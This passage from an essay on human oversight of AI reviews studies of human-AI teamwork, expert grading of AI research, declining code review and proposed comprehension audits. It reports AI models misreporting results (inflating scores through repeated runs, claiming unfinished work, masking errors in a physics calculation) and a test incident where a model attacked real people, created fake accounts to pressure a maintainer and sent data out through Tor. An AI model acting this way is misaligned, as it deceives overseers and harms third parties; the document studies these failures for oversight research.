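Bowkis and colleagues add that AI may make mistakes no human researcher would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an AI agent testing whether a model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. Studies by copies of one system may also share hidden assumptions. If ten independent studies each had a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous flaw, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a one-in-ten chance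 of being false, and all would miss the flaw if it were false, that chance is at least one in ten.

Human research has many of these faults, and other scientists usually correct them in time, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that a false assurance about a dangerous system could lead a company to deploy it before anyone found the mistake. The paper relies mostly on reasoning, and nobody has yet measured how the errors in AI safety research compare with those in human research.

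The Gemini experiment is some evidence that a critic can expose errors the judge would otherwise reward, but it used problems with definite answers. Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, say that existing protocols don't combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence well. Breaking up a question still helps whenever people can judge the parts better than the whole, but how often they can do so in safety research is unknown.

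### When people work with AI

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) emphasises how much this depended on which partner was stronger. Teams outperformed the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when that was the person, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that teams did worse than the better partner at making decisions but better at creating content, and that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

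A newer analysis covers generative AI, whereas the 2024 one mostly covered older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone, and results varied widely. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may partly reflect which tasks are easy to divide.

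These averages count against the idea that people keep an advantage in judging AI's decisions. If a person can't tell which of a good system's answers are wrong, her changes will make the results worse, as they would if she overrode a strong chess engine's moves.

People and AI did well together on one legal review task. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students debt cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor by default. The students had to check whether each case met seven legal requirements. Half had an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each requirement and quoted the passages that supported it. The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and 26% faster.

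The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted a few on points that unaided students got right. On six of the seven requirements, they were more accurate than the assistant alone or the unaided students, but their lead over the assistant was too small to be statistically reliable. They also had up to ten minutes per case, while the Los Angeles court's attorneys average about four.

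The task suits this kind of teamwork because finding the date of a debtor's last payment in 55 pages of documents is slow, but checking a quoted date against its source page takes seconds. If the assistant had given its conclusions without the passages, the students would still have had to do most of the searching.

Checking was harder when the AI gave opinions. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored teaching videos and then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The participants caught 44% of these planted errors (55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. If one score in 20 were wrong, these rates would produce 22 justified objections and 95 unjustified ones in every 1,000 scores.

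The experts revised their scores only 17% of the time when the AI was right and 21% of the time when it was wrong. Keeping their scores was sensible when the advice was bad, but it also meant that they often ignored good advice. They had scored each video before seeing the AI's opinion, which may have made them harder to mislead.

### What people noticed that the AI missed

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for a human advantage in questions on general knowledge, long documents, science and deception. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, got 68.9% right, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of people recruited online. Using confidence to choose between the model's answer and the people's gave 69.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and confidence was a poor predictor of which ones,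 with no predictive value at all on the deception questions.

Help from the model didn't solve the problem. When people saw its two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where its preferred answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could have been chance. Splitting questions into smaller parts helped with long documents but not with detecting deception. When the model was asked to break down a suspicious conversation about gardening, it wrote questions about gardening and none about whether the speaker was being deceptive.

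People did better than the model on only one set of questions, a test of deception called Hidden Agenda, where they scored 83.3% to the model's 81.7%, a difference of one question out of 60. The kinds of mistake differed more than the scores did. People noticed attempts to manipulate somebody, while the model noticed technical threats. On another set, about sabotage by AI agents, people recognised warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the model recognised harmful steps hidden in routine operations.

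These participants were members of the public, so they probably weren't relying on a deep understanding of computer security, but they knew how people deceive one another. The law students mostly needed to compare a claim with the passage beside it. The teaching experts could verify every planted error from the video, because the researchers had removed any that required outside knowledge. Where people had an advantage, it seems to have come from familiarity with human motives and from checking specific claims against evidence, not from the deeper understanding of the subject that the oversight argument relies on.

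That understanding might still have helped, but few of the studies included people who had it. One of the biology videos placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, when it happens before meiosis begins. The AI flagged the error, but all 12 teaching experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one admitted not knowing enough biology to judge it.

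## Human oversight of AI at work

Unlike the teaching experts who missed the mistake about meiosis, researchers who grade AI's attempts at their own research questions may have spent months on those questions. If deep understanding helps people oversee AI, it should help these researchers.

### Experts grading AI's research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing time for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on a conference scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave one result a 2 and the other a 1.

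The agents did all the engineering, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent was trying to detect when a model receives data unlike its training data. It designed six statistics based on the model's internal workings, found no advantage in any of them, and concluded that the internals offered nothing useful. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

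AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. A second agent, which saw only the finished paper, also objected that six failures didn't establish the conclusion. The main difference was that the human experts knew which faults were fatal, while the AI reviews listed these among many minor complaints. The first agent responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both papers deserved rejection, so these reviews don't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

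Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own answers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who took part in the study, acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI did find such attempts when it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain when both methods trained for about the same time, or 35% if judged generously. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain, but both models wrote up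 their methods as successes.

Both had inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs, which made a good result by chance more likely. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 points above its average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. To catch this, Epoch AI's researchers had to look at what the models had done as well as what they had written, and to know that the best of many runs can score well by chance. That knowledge applies to almost any experiment, so a careful overseer could use it in a field she knows less well.

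Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial in *Into the Unknown*. They collected 15 open research questions from ten scientists, mostly at US national laboratories, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions the scientists had set. Of the 135, 114 failed on integrity. Ninety papers didn't match their own code, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed.

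Some of these failures would have been easy to spot. Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its schedule. It then built its completion check from the same schedule, so the check reported that all 41 runs were done. Anyone who compared the results with the original plan could have noticed the missing experiments without knowing much about the science.

The standard was severe, since a paper failed if it missed a single condition, and nobody set the same tasks for people. Newer models also did much better on integrity. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed it. Astra also graded the papers, including its own, which is a reason for some caution about its lead.

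The scientists contributed their understanding to the trial mainly through the conditions. They described what a good paper would need, an AI model drafted the conditions from those descriptions, and the scientists checked and edited the drafts. Experts can therefore make some use of what they know without reading every paper, if they can say in advance what would make one good.

The newest models still fall short in some ordinary work too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

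These results all show that experts can judge AI's work on tasks they still do better than the AI. The oversight argument depends on the stronger claim that people remain good judges of systems that outperform them.

### How a physicist caught Claude adjusting results

*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) is the clearest account of an expert using deep understanding to oversee AI. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation using only written instructions. The calculation involved the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of debris produced when electrons collide with positrons. The usual approximations break down at one point in the distribution of that number, and Schwartz wanted Claude to repair the prediction there.

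After three days Claude had a 20-page draft that looked professional, and its plots agreed with a computer simulation. When Schwartz read the draft, a term containing ln(3), the natural logarithm of 3, looked wrong to him. When he questioned it, Claude replied that it had only been masking the problem by adjusting parameters to make the plots match, instead of looking for the errors behind the mismatch.

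A later plot was meant to show how uncertain the prediction was, and it looked almost too good. Physicists usually estimate this uncertainty by varying several parts of the calculation separately. Claude had decided that one of these variations was too large and dropped it, then smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. Schwartz knew the standard procedure, so he could tell that the plot no longer showed the uncertainty correctly.

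Schwartz was slower to find the worst error. The formula the whole paper depended on was wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and he missed the error at first. Once he suspected the formula, he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem.

Claude also didn't know which checks to run, so Schwartz used this what-if knowledge to choose them. One tested whether the prediction depended on an energy scale that physicists choose arbitrarily in the calculation, which it shouldn't. Another tested whether the new formula agreed with simpler, established results in the cases where those apply. Each check exposed mistakes, and Claude ran each one in about five minutes, far faster than a student could have.

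Schwartz also had OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini check Claude's calculations, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. But in a few places all three models missed the same terms, which Schwartz found himself.

Schwartz's account is good evidence for the third premise of the oversight argument, that oversight depends on understanding more than on performance, but it is one person's account, and several models have since surpassed the one he used. He deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve alone. Although he says he had to check every step, the project took two weeks instead of the usual year. An expert with a hundred such papers to approve would know just as much physics but couldn't give each paper the same attention.

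### Approving code without reading it

Programmers at AI companies are already in a similar position. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes several employees on what this is like. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

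Bodkin and colleagues chose these few remarks to support a proposal, so the remarks don't show how common the experience is. To measure the change more systematically, they studied public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. They counted what human reviewers did with 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes in each three-month period, and compared early 2024 with late 2025 and the first half of 2026.

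People formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that had no detectable AI involvement, the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers wrote 46% as many comments per thousand lines on these changes as they had in early 2024. For changes with traces of AI use, the figure was 36%. Review was rarest for changes from accounts that submit hundreds of them with automated tools. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these, down from about 50% in early 2024, though the share fell less among projects that were active throughout.

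A lower rate of comments doesn't necessarily mean less care. Code may need fewer comments if an AI reviewer has already caught the obvious mistakes, or if it contains the long stretches of routine code that AI often writes. The typical regular contributor also submitted 183% more code, or 2.83 times as much as before. If the figures described the same code, the total number of comments would be 2.83 × 0.46, or 1.3 times the earlier number, for changes without detected AI use, and 2.83 × 0.36, or about the same as before, for changes with it. This calculation is rough because the figures cover somewhat different groups, but it suggests reviewers may be working as hard as ever, with their attention spread over nearly three times as much code.

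Public projects may also differ from the companies' private ones. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how often staff step in to correct AI agents, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone who steps in because a program crashed may not understand how it works.

### Too hard to understand or too plentiful to read

An overseer can fail because no one could explain the work to her in the time available, or because there is too much of it. The 17 million lines that proved the Riemann hypothesis had both problems at first. Most code at an AI company probably has only the second problem, since a competent programmer could understand almost any page of it. Bodkin and colleagues expect the quantity of AI's work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces things that experts can't understand.

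The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched about 40,000 records from its old tests for bad behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The records contained nearly four million messages. Most individual messages may well have been easy to follow, but at ten seconds each, one person would need about five and a half years of full-time work to read them all.

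More readers, random samples and automatic searches help when there is too much to read. They do little when no reader can follow the work, which then needs a better explanation or a test that works without one. Explanations can also worsen the first problem by adding more text to read. Both problems occur together when the writing is bad. David Africa, who graded one of the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues, found it so dense and hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done.

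A company could find out whether its engineers lack understanding or time by choosing a piece of work at random and giving a good engineer a week to understand it. If she can then explain it, her colleagues have adequate understanding but too little time to use it. In that case people may well have the advantage described in the oversight argument, but the company gets no benefit from it.

### The cost of looking for rare errors

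As AI gets better, an overseer has to read more to find each remaining mistake. Suppose she takes *t* hours to review a change, a share *p* of the changes contain a serious error, and she catches a share *d* of those errors. The time she spends per error caught is

*t* / (*p* × *d*)

If a reviewer takes 15 minutes per change and catches 80% of errors, she spends about six hours for each error she catches when 1 change in 20 is bad. When 1 in 1,000 is bad, she spends about 312 hours, or nearly eight weeks of full-time work. Reading every change would then be a waste for ordinary bugs, but it may be worthwhile for a flaw that gets into the training of a new model, because the company might have to train the model again and might never notice the flaw.

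At 20 reviews a week, she would come across a serious error about once a week in the first case and about once a year in the second. In the second case, she will conclude from experience that reading closely is pointless. A manager who compares reviewers by speed will probably favour whoever skims, at least until the yearly error occurs.

She also gets less practice. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a very reliable system gives people few chances to learn from its mistakes, so they don't notice their own understanding fading. They can carry on as usual while the AI makes up for what they no longer know. When something unusual goes wrong, they may be unable to work out which assumption failed.

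Some experimental evidence supports part of this. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, published in 2026, in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't make them significantly faster. Reading and debugging are much of the work of reviewing AI-written code. But the experiments tested how people learn a new skill, so they don't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

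In the long run, the greater worry for oversight may be that people don't learn the skills they need to check AI's work. Schwartz was relieved to hand the simulations and curve fitting to Claude, but he says graduate students learn largely by doing this kind of work. He could recognise a suspicious term because he had spent years on such calculations. If his students delegate theirs, they may publish sooner but be worse at catching the next model's mistakes.

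### How much understanding to require

Lin and colleagues want institutions to define a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding of a task that a person must keep for their oversight to be meaningful. They don't ask people to keep every manual skill. A programmer may forget a language's exact syntax but must be able to reason about how a program could fail. A doctor can diagnose with AI's help, as long as she can notice contradictions and knows when to pass a case to someone else.

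They also claim that oversight often fails suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. This is plausible for emergencies, where someone either can or can't work out what went wrong in time. But theirs is a position paper, and it supports the claim more with argument than with measurement. Understanding might just as well decline gradually, in which case any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, though it can still be useful, like the pass mark in a driving test.

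Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand what the systems can and can't do. A design requirement can't guarantee that the person on duty has learned this. Bodkin and colleagues also object that the article doesn't specify well how much understanding is enough. They point out that rules which apply only once a company releases a model don't cover the risks of using it for research inside the company.

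Their own proposal, the comprehension audit, tests the people directly. Suppose a team has used hundreds of AI agents to change how a model is trained. An independent auditor with access to the company's code and records picks this change, studies it, and calls the team at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The team has to explain what the change does, why they chose it over the alternatives, and how it might fail. They can use AI to find and display information, but not to answer the auditor's questions.

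The depth required depends on the subject. Somebody on the team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves, and the process that led to it. Good familiarity is enough for the main findings and the analysis of results. The team isn't expected to explain the trained model's behavior more deeply than the field can. Different people can answer different questions, since one person rarely knows everything about a large project.

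If the team fails, the company must pause any release, internal or public, that depends on the change until the team closes the gap. After repeated failures, the company would suspend the whole unit's permission to release and withdraw earlier releases. A team with a smaller gap gets a conditional pass with a deadline.

Auditors need to check only a random sample of projects, as with spot checks of a long task. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in 20 would fail, 90 audits are needed for the same chance. A modest audit programme would therefore soon reveal that people across a company had lost track of their work, but it could easily miss the same problem in a single team.

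The meetings take little time, about 150 person-hours in total if six people attend each of the 17. The auditors' preparation demands more, because they have to be experts and stay with the company for months, and few such people exist. But the largest burden is the time everyone else must spend understanding work they could otherwise just approve. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with Claude's code. A company that enforced these audits would accept that bottleneck, perhaps while its competitors did not. Bodkin and colleagues admit that competition could weaken the audits and think binding rules for all companies would be the best protection.

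The audit excuses teams from explaining a model's internals. Without this exemption, no team could pass, but it leaves out some of what an overseer most needs to know. A team could explain every line of its training code without knowing why the resulting model cheats on tests.

Passing an audit also doesn't mean that someone will catch the errors. Schwartz would presumably have passed one on his subject, but he still missed the wrong formula at first. An organisation can test detection directly by telling an AI to sabotage some of its work and seeing whether anyone notices. Bodkin and colleagues describe such a proposal, though they say it mostly tests automated monitoring. Planting mistakes for human reviewers would also give them practice at catching errors, which they don't get from a reliable system. No AI company has yet tried comprehension audits, so nobody knows how many teams would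 pass or whether those that did would make fewer mistakes.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

An incident at AISI in July 2026 gives reason to doubt that AI systems will need less oversight if they come to understand their work better than their overseers do. AISI was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's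 usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the test doesn't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were only part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

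Similarly, GPT-4o could tell that its word didn't rhyme once somebody asked. Mythos 5 may not have considered the question properly while working on the task, or it may have settled on a convenient answer. In either case, it could say what an attack would do, but this didn't reliably stop it from carrying one out. An overseer who had questioned the model beforehand and heard the right answers would have been wrongly reassured. Better understanding might make a model's answers even more accurate, but someone would also have to watch what it did.

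AISI recounts that on the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code, and stopped all related tests. The warning came from a fairly simple check that could pick out suspicious-looking traffic without matching Mythos 5's understanding of hacking.
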